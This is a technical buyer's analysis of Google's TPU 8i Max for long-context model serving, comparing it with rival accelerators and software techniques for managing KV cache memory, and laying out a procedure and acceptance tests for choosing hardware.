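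Models from 2023 to 2025 often became less accurate as their inputs grew, long before the window was full. Many were more likely to miss a fact in the middle than one near the beginning or end. They were better at locating one distinctive sentence than at combining several facts from different places. Those results are a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer, but they are a good reason to test, and to be sceptical of a test that only requires finding a single sentence.

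A buyer can ask the model the same questions with the full context, with a summary of it, and with only the passages that a search engine selects. The questions should resemble the real work, and the evidence needed to answer them should appear at different points in the text. With 100 questions, a difference of five percentage points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If the model does as well with 100,000 selected tokens as with a million, the buyer can shrink its caches by 90% and probably doesn't need TPU 8i Max.

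### Software alternatives

Several software techniques attack the same problem as TPU 8i Max, and most also work on hardware that customers can already rent.

| Technique | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Compute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | saved only if the model also compresses its cache | saved | saved | may skip relevant tokens |
| Lower-precision cache | saved | saved | saved only if the arithmetic also uses fewer bits | rounding errors |
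| Prefix sharing | saved | saved if the software reads the shared part once per group | saved in prefill | contexts must begin identically |
| Moving caches to host memory or storage | saved | not saved | saved, compared with discarding them | delay on reloading |
| Context compaction | saved | saved | saved in later calls | lost details |
| Separate prefill and decode machines | not saved | not saved | not saved, but better used | moving the cache between machines |

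Sparse attention can save the most, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows, but a buyer usually has to choose a model whose developer trained it with sparse attention, then check that the model doesn't miss information in the context. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for coding agents because long cached histories are costly, but that doesn't show that the models stay accurate.

**Lower precision** is useful for idle caches as well as active ones. Arya and colleagues replayed the busiest hour of Deep Research traffic with a tenth of the memory needed to keep every cache. When the system discarded the caches unused for longest, 63% of calls had to recompute their context. Even a perfect policy, which always discarded the cache whose next use was furthest in the future, left 31% to recompute. Keeping 4-bit copies of the displaced caches reduced the figure to 13.6%. The replay contained no text, so it couldn't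 measure how the 4-bit copies would affect answers. A company should compare answers before and after a cache is converted to 4 bits.

**Prefix sharing** doesn't affect accuracy, and it's easy to confuse with the high reuse rates in the traces. Reuse in the traces means that an agent's next call reads the agent's own history from the cache. This saves prefill but no memory, and a workload can have 95% reuse without any sharing.

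*Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) tests an artificial coding workload of 48 sessions in five groups. The sessions in each group share a starting text of 128,000 tokens, and inputs grow to as many as 160,000 tokens. If every session reached that length, separate caches would hold 7.7 million tokens, but storing each group's starting text only once would reduce the total to about 2.2 million.

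**Moving caches out of HBM** works well when the link is fast enough. The 119,000 cached tokens of a median *TraceLab* call take up 8.4 GB with DeepSeek-V3. A PCIe 5 link like Ironwood's could reload them from the host in about 0.13 seconds, while recomputing them would take at least 2.2 seconds. A pause of 6 to 10 seconds leaves time to move such a cache out and back, although many sessions may compete for the link. Caches take longer to reload from solid-state drives. In the test with 48 sessions, a better method of fetching caches from drives hardly changed the mean or median wait for the first token, because the shared text was used so often that it stayed in ordinary memory. Vahdat and Lohmeyer also list a dedicated KV cache storage system among Google's new products.

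Discarding caches sooner may be enough. In the Deep Research data, removing caches after an hour without use cut peak memory from 502 TB to 141 TB, while the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%.

Requests also have to reach the machine that holds their cache, which no accelerator can ensure. Arya and colleagues found 89% reuse when two consecutive calls to the same model went to the same deployment (a separate instance of the serving system), and 29% when the second call went to another deployment in the same region. Even with unlimited memory, 20.2% of calls have to recompute their context if deployments can't exchange caches, compared with 5.4% if they can. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say the newest feature of Google's routing program, Inference Gateway, cuts the wait for the first token by more than 70%, but they don't say which workload produced that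 figure.

**Compaction** replaces a long history with a short summary. Zhu and colleagues detected it in 9.7% of coding sessions, usually in the middle of a task, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. It was much more common in Codex than in Claude Code, which fits Codex's shorter context window. A larger window postpones compaction and the resulting loss of detail, so long-context hardware helps agents that work for hours. Each compaction also requires a new cache for the summary, so very frequent compaction wastes prefill.

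**Separate machines for prefill and decode** stop one user's million-token prefill from delaying everyone else's output. DeepSeek runs V3 this way. This suits a new video or codebase, where prefill takes long enough, at several minutes, to justify sending 70 GB of cache across a network. It suits a coding agent's typical call less well, because that call adds 875 tokens to a cache already on the decode machine. Zhu and colleagues suggest routing calls by the amount of new text, so that only large additions go to the prefill machines.

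### A procedure for choosing

A company that already runs agents can get most of what it needs from its logs:

1. **Measure context lengths.** Record the input and output tokens of every model call, and look at the 99th percentile as well as the median. In Microsoft's data, a Deep Research session at the 99th percentile needed as much cache as 267,000 tokens of Llama-2-70B, several times the median context at the 30th call.
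2. **Count simultaneous sessions, including idle ones.** The average number is the rate at which sessions start multiplied by how long the system keeps each cache. Deep Research started about 3,600 sessions an hour, so keeping every cache for an hour after its last use would mean about 3,600 idle caches at any time.
3. **Find the shared part.** *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reconstructs conversations by checking whether an earlier call's messages and response appear unchanged at the start of a later one. The same comparison between different agents shows how much text they could share. Logs that record text in blocks of 512 tokens can miss shorter matches.
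4. **Set a target for the whole task.** *CacheWise* (2026) argues that the time to complete a session is a better measure for coding agents than the delay of each token. In *TraceLab*, a request took 4.3 minutes on average. If decode accounted for 90 seconds of that, making it twice as fast would save 45 seconds, or 17%.
5. **Identify the present bottleneck.** Frequent cache evictions point to capacity. Decode close to the chip's peak bandwidth points to bandwidth, and long waits before the first token often point to prefill or queues. The company should try the software remedies at this stage and then measure again.

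The bottleneck that remains largely determines the choice.

| Remaining bottleneck | Value of TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|
| HBM capacity | good if capacity doubles, but Google hasn't confirmed it |
| HBM bandwidth in decode | good, though two TPU 8i chips offer the same total |
| Compute in prefill | good, with the same qualification |
| Traffic between chips | depends on the undisclosed links |
| Tools, people or misrouted requests | very little |
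| Floor space | good, if the site can power and cool the denser rack |

### Two workloads for one rack

Suppose a drug company has room for one more rack. It wants to give 100 researchers simultaneous access to a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, each with a private context of a million tokens and an output speed of at least 50 tokens a second. The weights and caches take up about 7.4 TB. A rack of 32 TPU 8i chips has 9.2 TB of HBM, so they fit even with 10% of it set aside.

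The TPU 8i rack is too slow, however. Reading 7.4 TB takes 27 milliseconds, so each researcher gets at most 37 tokens a second. With a rack of 32 TPU 8i Max packages, each gets at most 75. If attention and memory fall as far short of their peaks as they did in Google's tests of Ironwood, the speeds drop to about 28 and 57, and only the TPU 8i Max rack meets the target. The result doesn't depend on the unconfirmed HBM capacity, because the data would fit even if each package had only 288 GB.

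Two racks of TPU 8i would also do the job, so the company would choose the denser rack only because it lacks space for two. It could avoid the denser rack by switching to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if that model's answers were good enough. V4-Pro's weights and 100 of its million-token caches take up roughly 1.3 TB, which a single TPU 8i rack can read in under five milliseconds.

Now suppose the same rack has to serve 2,000 people in short chats, each with a 10,000-token context, and the company still uses the DeepSeek-V3 design. The weights and caches take up 1.7 TB, and one TPU 8i rack can read them in 6.3 milliseconds, which limits each person to 158 tokens a second. Even at half that speed, everyone gets more than the required 50. TPU 8i Max could produce the text faster, but most people couldn't read it any faster. Companies with models small enough to fit on one chip have another reason to prefer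 TPU 8i, because they can add capacity one chip at a time.

### When TPU 8t or TPU 8tx fits better

TPU 8t is the right choice for training a large model from scratch. Google Cloud also recommends it for work with very large embeddings, the tables of numbers that recommendation systems use to represent users and products. An operator that runs prefill on separate machines might consider it too, since one TPU 8t has about 25% more peak FP4 compute than one TPU 8i.

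TPU 8tx is for organisations that have to protect data while the chip is processing it. Walker reports that customers can also tune models on private data without moving it to different servers, and that Google promises up to half the latency of TPU 8t. The drug company might need that protection for its unpublished compounds, but it would give up a lot of speed. If TPU 8tx has the same memory bandwidth as TPU 8t, the company would need about 2.6 TPU 8tx chips to match one TPU 8i Max package.

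## Comparing rivals, getting access and testing the system

TPU 8i Max's closest rivals are Nvidia's Rubin R200 and AMD's MI455X, but it also competes with the ordinary TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware gives the peak compute of both rivals and the R200's bandwidth, and its article *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* gives their memory capacities. AMD stated a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s when it previewed the MI455X's product series in June 2025, and may have changed the figure since.

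| Per package | TPU 8i Max | Nvidia R200 | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 compute | about 20.2 PFLOPS (derived) | 50 PFLOPS for inference | 40 PFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | about 17.2 TB/s (derived) | 22 TB/s | 19.6 TB/s (2025 preview) |
| HBM capacity | 576 GB (best estimate) | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| FP4 operations per byte of bandwidth | about 1,174 | about 2,270 | about 2,040 |
| Time to read all HBM once | 33 ms | 13 ms | 22 ms |

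TPU 8i Max has about 40% of the R200's peak compute and 78% of its bandwidth, and about 51% of the MI455X's peak compute and 88% of its bandwidth. Nvidia rates the R200 at 50 FP4 PFLOPS for inference but only 35 for training, so a buyer should ask what conditions a model must meet to reach 50.

One TPU 8i Max has 40% of the R200's peak compute, up from 20% for one TPU 8i, but only because Google put two chips in the package. The gap per chip is unchanged, although Tom's Hardware concludes that the compute gap is closing.

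TPU 8i Max trails the R200 by more in compute than in bandwidth, so it compares better in decode than in prefill. For one user with a million-token context on DeepSeek-V3, the R200's bandwidth allows a token every 4.0 milliseconds, compared with 5.2 on TPU 8i Max. Prefill for the million tokens takes at least 51 seconds at the R200's FP4 peak and 127 seconds at TPU 8i Max's.

However, this job doesn't fit on one R200. The 4-bit weights and the cache need 406 GB, and the R200 has 288 GB. The MI455X is also too small, because it has 432 GB but only 389 GB once 10% is set aside for working space. One TPU 8i Max can hold the job if it has 576 GB, but not if it has 384 GB. Two R200s would hold it easily and would have over 2.5 times the bandwidth of one TPU 8i Max.

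### From speed to cost per token

Speed per package doesn't determine which hardware is cheapest, because packages differ in price:

cost per token = hourly cost of the system ÷ tokens it produces in an hour

Even without a price for TPU 8i Max, a buyer can work out its break-even price relative to the R200. Suppose a company spreads many DeepSeek-V3 jobs evenly over a large group of either R200s or TPU 8i Max packages, and each job starts by reading a million tokens. If the model then writes 500 tokens, the R200s need 41% as much package time, so TPU 8i Max is cheaper only if a package costs less than 41% as much per hour as an R200. If the model writes 50,000 tokens, decode takes up more of the job and the break-even price rises to 66% of the R200's.

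These percentages assume that both systems reach the same share of their peak speeds. If the R200 reached 30% of its peak in prefill and TPU 8i Max reached 60%, TPU 8i Max would have 81% of the R200's prefill speed instead of 40%. Hourly cost also has to include hosts, networking, power and idle time.

Google may have room to charge less. Tom's Hardware cites a Bank of America estimate that using MediaTek as a design partner alongside Broadcom could cut Google's cost per chip by up to 30%. MediaTek reportedly designs TPU 8i, but Google decides how much of any saving to pass on to customers. Google Cloud says the trading firm Citadel Securities runs research workloads two to four times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost. Google doesn't name the hardware Citadel used before, and financial research may have little in common with long-context inference.

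Tom's Hardware argues that Google makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. One unit of TPU 8t has 9,600 chips, while Nvidia's NVLink network joins at most 576 accelerators. The advantage is smaller for inference. A network of 576 R200s would have 28,800 PFLOPS and about 12,700 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A pod of 1,024 TPU 8i Max packages would have less compute but more bandwidth, at about 20,700 PFLOPS and 17,600 TB/s. A pod of 512 packages would have less of both.

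### HBM3e or HBM4

The R200 and MI455X use HBM4, while TPU 8i uses the older HBM3e. The R200 gets 22 TB/s of bandwidth from eight stacks (2,750 GB/s each), more than TPU 8i Max would get from sixteen stacks of HBM3e.

Tom's Hardware describes Google's choice as an apparent trade-off to lower cost and improve yield, the share of manufactured parts that work. It bases this on TPU 8t, which has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but 11.5% less bandwidth. It attributes the lower bandwidth to slower memory, citing The Next Platform.

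TPU 8t has less memory bandwidth than Ironwood because it has fewer HBM stacks, even though each one is faster. Ironwood's eight stacks supply about 920 GB/s each, while TPU 8t's six supply about 1,090 GB/s each. HBM3e may still be cheaper and easier to obtain than HBM4, but TPU 8t's bandwidth isn't evidence of that.

For a buyer, the main difference is the balance between capacity and speed. If each token requires reading the full HBM, the R200 can produce at most 76 tokens a second for each user and TPU 8i Max at most 30. A large, slower memory suits agents whose caches are idle most of the time, as in Microsoft's Deep Research traffic, while HBM4 is better for a smaller set of caches in constant use.

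### Nvidia's specialised inference hardware

In September 2025 Nvidia also announced Rubin CPX, a specialised processor for prefill with 30 FP4 PFLOPS and 128 GB of GDDR7, memory that is cheaper and slower than HBM but fast enough for prefill. On peak compute alone, a Rubin CPX would read the million tokens in about 86 seconds. Nvidia planned to release it at the end of 2026, but that may have changed, so a buyer should ask whether it is on sale.

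Nvidia is also using technology from the chip company Groq for inference, according to Kitson. Groq designed its chips to keep a model's weights in SRAM, which allows very fast decode. Its first-generation chip has 230 MB of SRAM, so a million-token DeepSeek-V3 cache would fill about 306 of these chips. Such chips would need GPUs or other processors beside them to hold long contexts.

Google's approach is simpler to operate because one type of package handles both prefill and decode. Nvidia's separate processors could be cheaper for an operator with enough traffic to keep each type busy.

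### When and where customers can get it

The only launch date for TPU 8i Max is 2027, which Kitson attributes to Bloomberg. Customers may have to wait, as they have for the ordinary TPU 8i. In April, Tom's Hardware wrote that Google Cloud customers would get that chip later in 2026, but Google Cloud still listed it as "Coming soon" after the November announcement, more than six months later. If TPU 8i Max takes at least as long, it won't arrive before the middle of 2027.

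Companies can register interest in eighth-generation TPUs through a Google Cloud form. In April, Google announced that it would offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, each with 72 GPUs, on its cloud. Customers may eventually be able to test both companies' hardware there.

Companies can also buy TPUs to install in their own data centres. 刘 reports that Google announced these sales in April, made its first deliveries in the second quarter and expects much more revenue from them in 2027. Google hasn't said which customers will be able to buy TPU 8i Max outright.

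Oracle's cloud is a third possible source. Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs, and Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, gives 2027 as the launch date. The companies have not disclosed prices, capacity or which TPUs Oracle will offer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Customers therefore can't count on finding TPU 8i Max there.

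TPUs in Oracle's data centres will connect to each other through Google's ICI links and optical switches, and to everything else through Oracle's Acceleron network (CBINEWS, *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成*, 2026). Models that stay within a pod should run at about the same speed as on Google Cloud. Loading documents or stored KV caches could be faster or slower, because that data crosses Oracle's network. Oracle also plans to offer Cerebras's wafer-sized chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chip, which would give its customers more alternatives to compare.

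### Limited supply

Customers have reserved Google's entire existing TPU inventory, according to Kitson, who also reports shortages of memory and production capacity. Anthropic has a commitment for 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, and Kitson reports that it has agreed to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Meta will rent 500,000 to 800,000 chips by 2027 if its initial tests go well.

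TPU 8i Max needs the same parts as TPU 8i, so Google has to make more chips or supply fewer ordinary TPU 8i systems. It plans to make more, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). Liu's *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (2026) describes MediaTek's TPU orders for 2026 as strong. A small customer should still get a delivery date in the contract.

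The timing of a successor also matters to buyers. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reports that rising demand is leading Google to release TPUs more often. A next-generation chip involving MediaTek may ship in the first quarter of 2028, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026). If TPU 8i Max arrives late in 2027, a company that buys it could see a newer TPU within months, while one that rents by the month could switch to the newer chip.

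### What the software has to handle

Nvidia's CUDA programming platform gives it an advantage because many companies have built their software around it. 刘 writes that moving to other chips brings extra adaptation and migration costs. Google Cloud lists several ways to run models on TPUs:

| Software | Use | Support on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| JAX | writing and running numerical programs | direct |
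| TorchTPU | running programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI library | open source since October 2026 |
| vLLM | serving models to many users | `vllm-tpu` for JAX models, `vllm-torchtpu` for PyTorch models |
| SGLang | serving models to many users | `sglang-jax` for JAX, `sglang-torch` for PyTorch |

TorchTPU runs PyTorch code without a rewrite, which removes much of the work of moving to TPUs. But some models rely on kernels (small programs for operations such as attention) written specifically for Nvidia GPUs, and those kernels need TPU versions.

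Google Cloud lists this software for TPUs in general. It hasn't said which versions will support TPU 8i Max or how the package will appear to them. If each package appears as four devices, a system with eight packages has 32. JAX lets a programmer arrange devices in a grid called a mesh, which here could be 8 packages × 2 chips × 2 cores. The program can then keep the most frequent exchanges inside a package and use the slower links between packages for the rest. If it treats the 32 devices as a single row, the answers will still be correct, but heavy traffic may cross the slower links.

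vLLM and SGLang need the same information to decide how to divide layers and caches. They also need a plan for failures, since replacing a package with one broken chip removes a working chip as well. A buyer should ask whether the package can keep running on its remaining chip.

Engineers can start preparing on Ironwood, which also presents two devices per chip. They can test how the software divides a model and manages its caches, but not how fast it will run in FP4, because Google introduced native FP4 arithmetic with the eighth generation. Software tuned for TPU 8i should need few changes for TPU 8i Max if the chips are identical.

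### An acceptance test

A buyer should run the same tests on one TPU 8i Max, one TPU 8i and two TPU 8i chips in separate packages. Comparing the Max with one TPU 8i tests Google's claim of doubling, and comparing it with two shows whether putting the chips in one package makes them faster. All three setups should use the same number formats, the same software version and the same model, one small enough to fit on a single TPU 8i.

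| Measurement | Result that supports the claim or estimate | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | about 518 GB after working space, which supports the 576 GB estimate | about 346 GB, which points to 384 GB in total; Google has made no capacity claim |
| HBM bandwidth | about twice TPU 8i's with all devices reading at once | clearly less than twice |
| Link between the two chips | faster than the link between separate packages, though Google has published no speed | no faster, so the package mainly saves space |
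| Time to first token | about half of TPU 8i's | little improvement |
| Tokens per second for one user | about twice TPU 8i's at a million tokens | much less than twice |
| Many sessions | about twice as many active sessions at the same delay | large gains for one user that disappear under load |
| Power | more tokens per joule than a TPU 8i rack | the same number or fewer |
| Cost per token | lower than two TPU 8i chips at the same delay; Google has made no claim for TPU 8i Max | higher, unless the saved floor space is worth the difference |

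To measure usable HBM, the buyer should start the serving software, load the model and then fill each device's remaining memory until an allocation fails. The bandwidth test needs arrays much larger than the package's 768 MB of SRAM, or it will partly measure SRAM. If the package has four devices, each should read at close to 4,300 GB/s, or about 3,700 GB/s if it reaches the same 86% of peak that Google's engineers reached on Ironwood. The buyer should run the devices together for several minutes, because the package may slow down if it overheats or reaches its power limit.

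Links need two tests. Sending 16 kilobytes between each pair of devices measures the fixed delay, which matters in decode, and sending a gigabyte measures the bandwidth, which matters in prefill. The pairs should include two cores on one chip, two chips in one package and two chips in different packages.

**Long contexts.** The next table gives the range of results a buyer could expect for DeepSeek-V3 on one TPU 8i Max with 576 GB. The slower results assume that attention runs in 16-bit and falls as far short of its peak as in the earlier Ironwood-based estimates.

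| | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, at peak FP4 speed | 2.5 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| Time to first token, slower estimate | 21 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Tokens per second, at peak bandwidth | 625 | 194 |
| Tokens per second, slower estimate | about 570 | about 156 |

A slow result wouldn't by itself contradict Google's claim, because Google has promised a doubling but no particular speed. If TPU 8i Max and two separate TPU 8i chips both took 21 minutes, the doubling would be real but the shared package would add no speed.

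Each prompt should begin with different text. Otherwise the software may reuse an earlier cache, and the test will measure a lookup instead of prefill. The buyer should also discard the first run at each length, since it may include the time XLA takes to compile the program.

**Many sessions.** A realistic test replays the company's own logs, including the pauses between calls, and adds sessions until the slowest 1% of calls take too long. It should also record how often the system discards caches. If TPU 8i Max handles twice as many active sessions but no more idle ones, its bandwidth has doubled without any increase in usable capacity. A company without logs could combine the call lengths and timings in *TraceLab* with made-up text.

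**Power and cost.** The power meter should measure the whole rack, including hosts and pumps, because shared equipment is the most likely source of the gain per watt that Google promises. The gain was 11% in the earlier example, so the measurement error must be much smaller than that. The test should compare racks at the same delay per user.

A cost estimate needs to assume a realistic level of use. At an assumed $10 an hour and 156 tokens a second, a million output tokens cost about $17.80. If the package is busy only half the time, the same tokens cost about $35.60. Prefill adds to both figures.

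### Public benchmarks

Independent results could save a buyer some of this work once Google ships the system. The industry group MLCommons publishes MLPerf Inference results, which show speed under set limits on delay, and participants can also submit power measurements. In 2025 it added DeepSeek-R1, which has the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3, so a TPU 8i Max result on that model would help check the estimates here. SemiAnalysis' InferenceMAX compares speed per user with total output and cost, and its tests are rerun often enough to show the effect of software updates.

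Both began with contexts far shorter than a million tokens, so a good score would be weak evidence of how well TPU 8i Max does the work Google built it for. The most useful addition would be a test at 128,000 and one million tokens, with separate results for prefill and decode and a note on whether the caches were already in memory.
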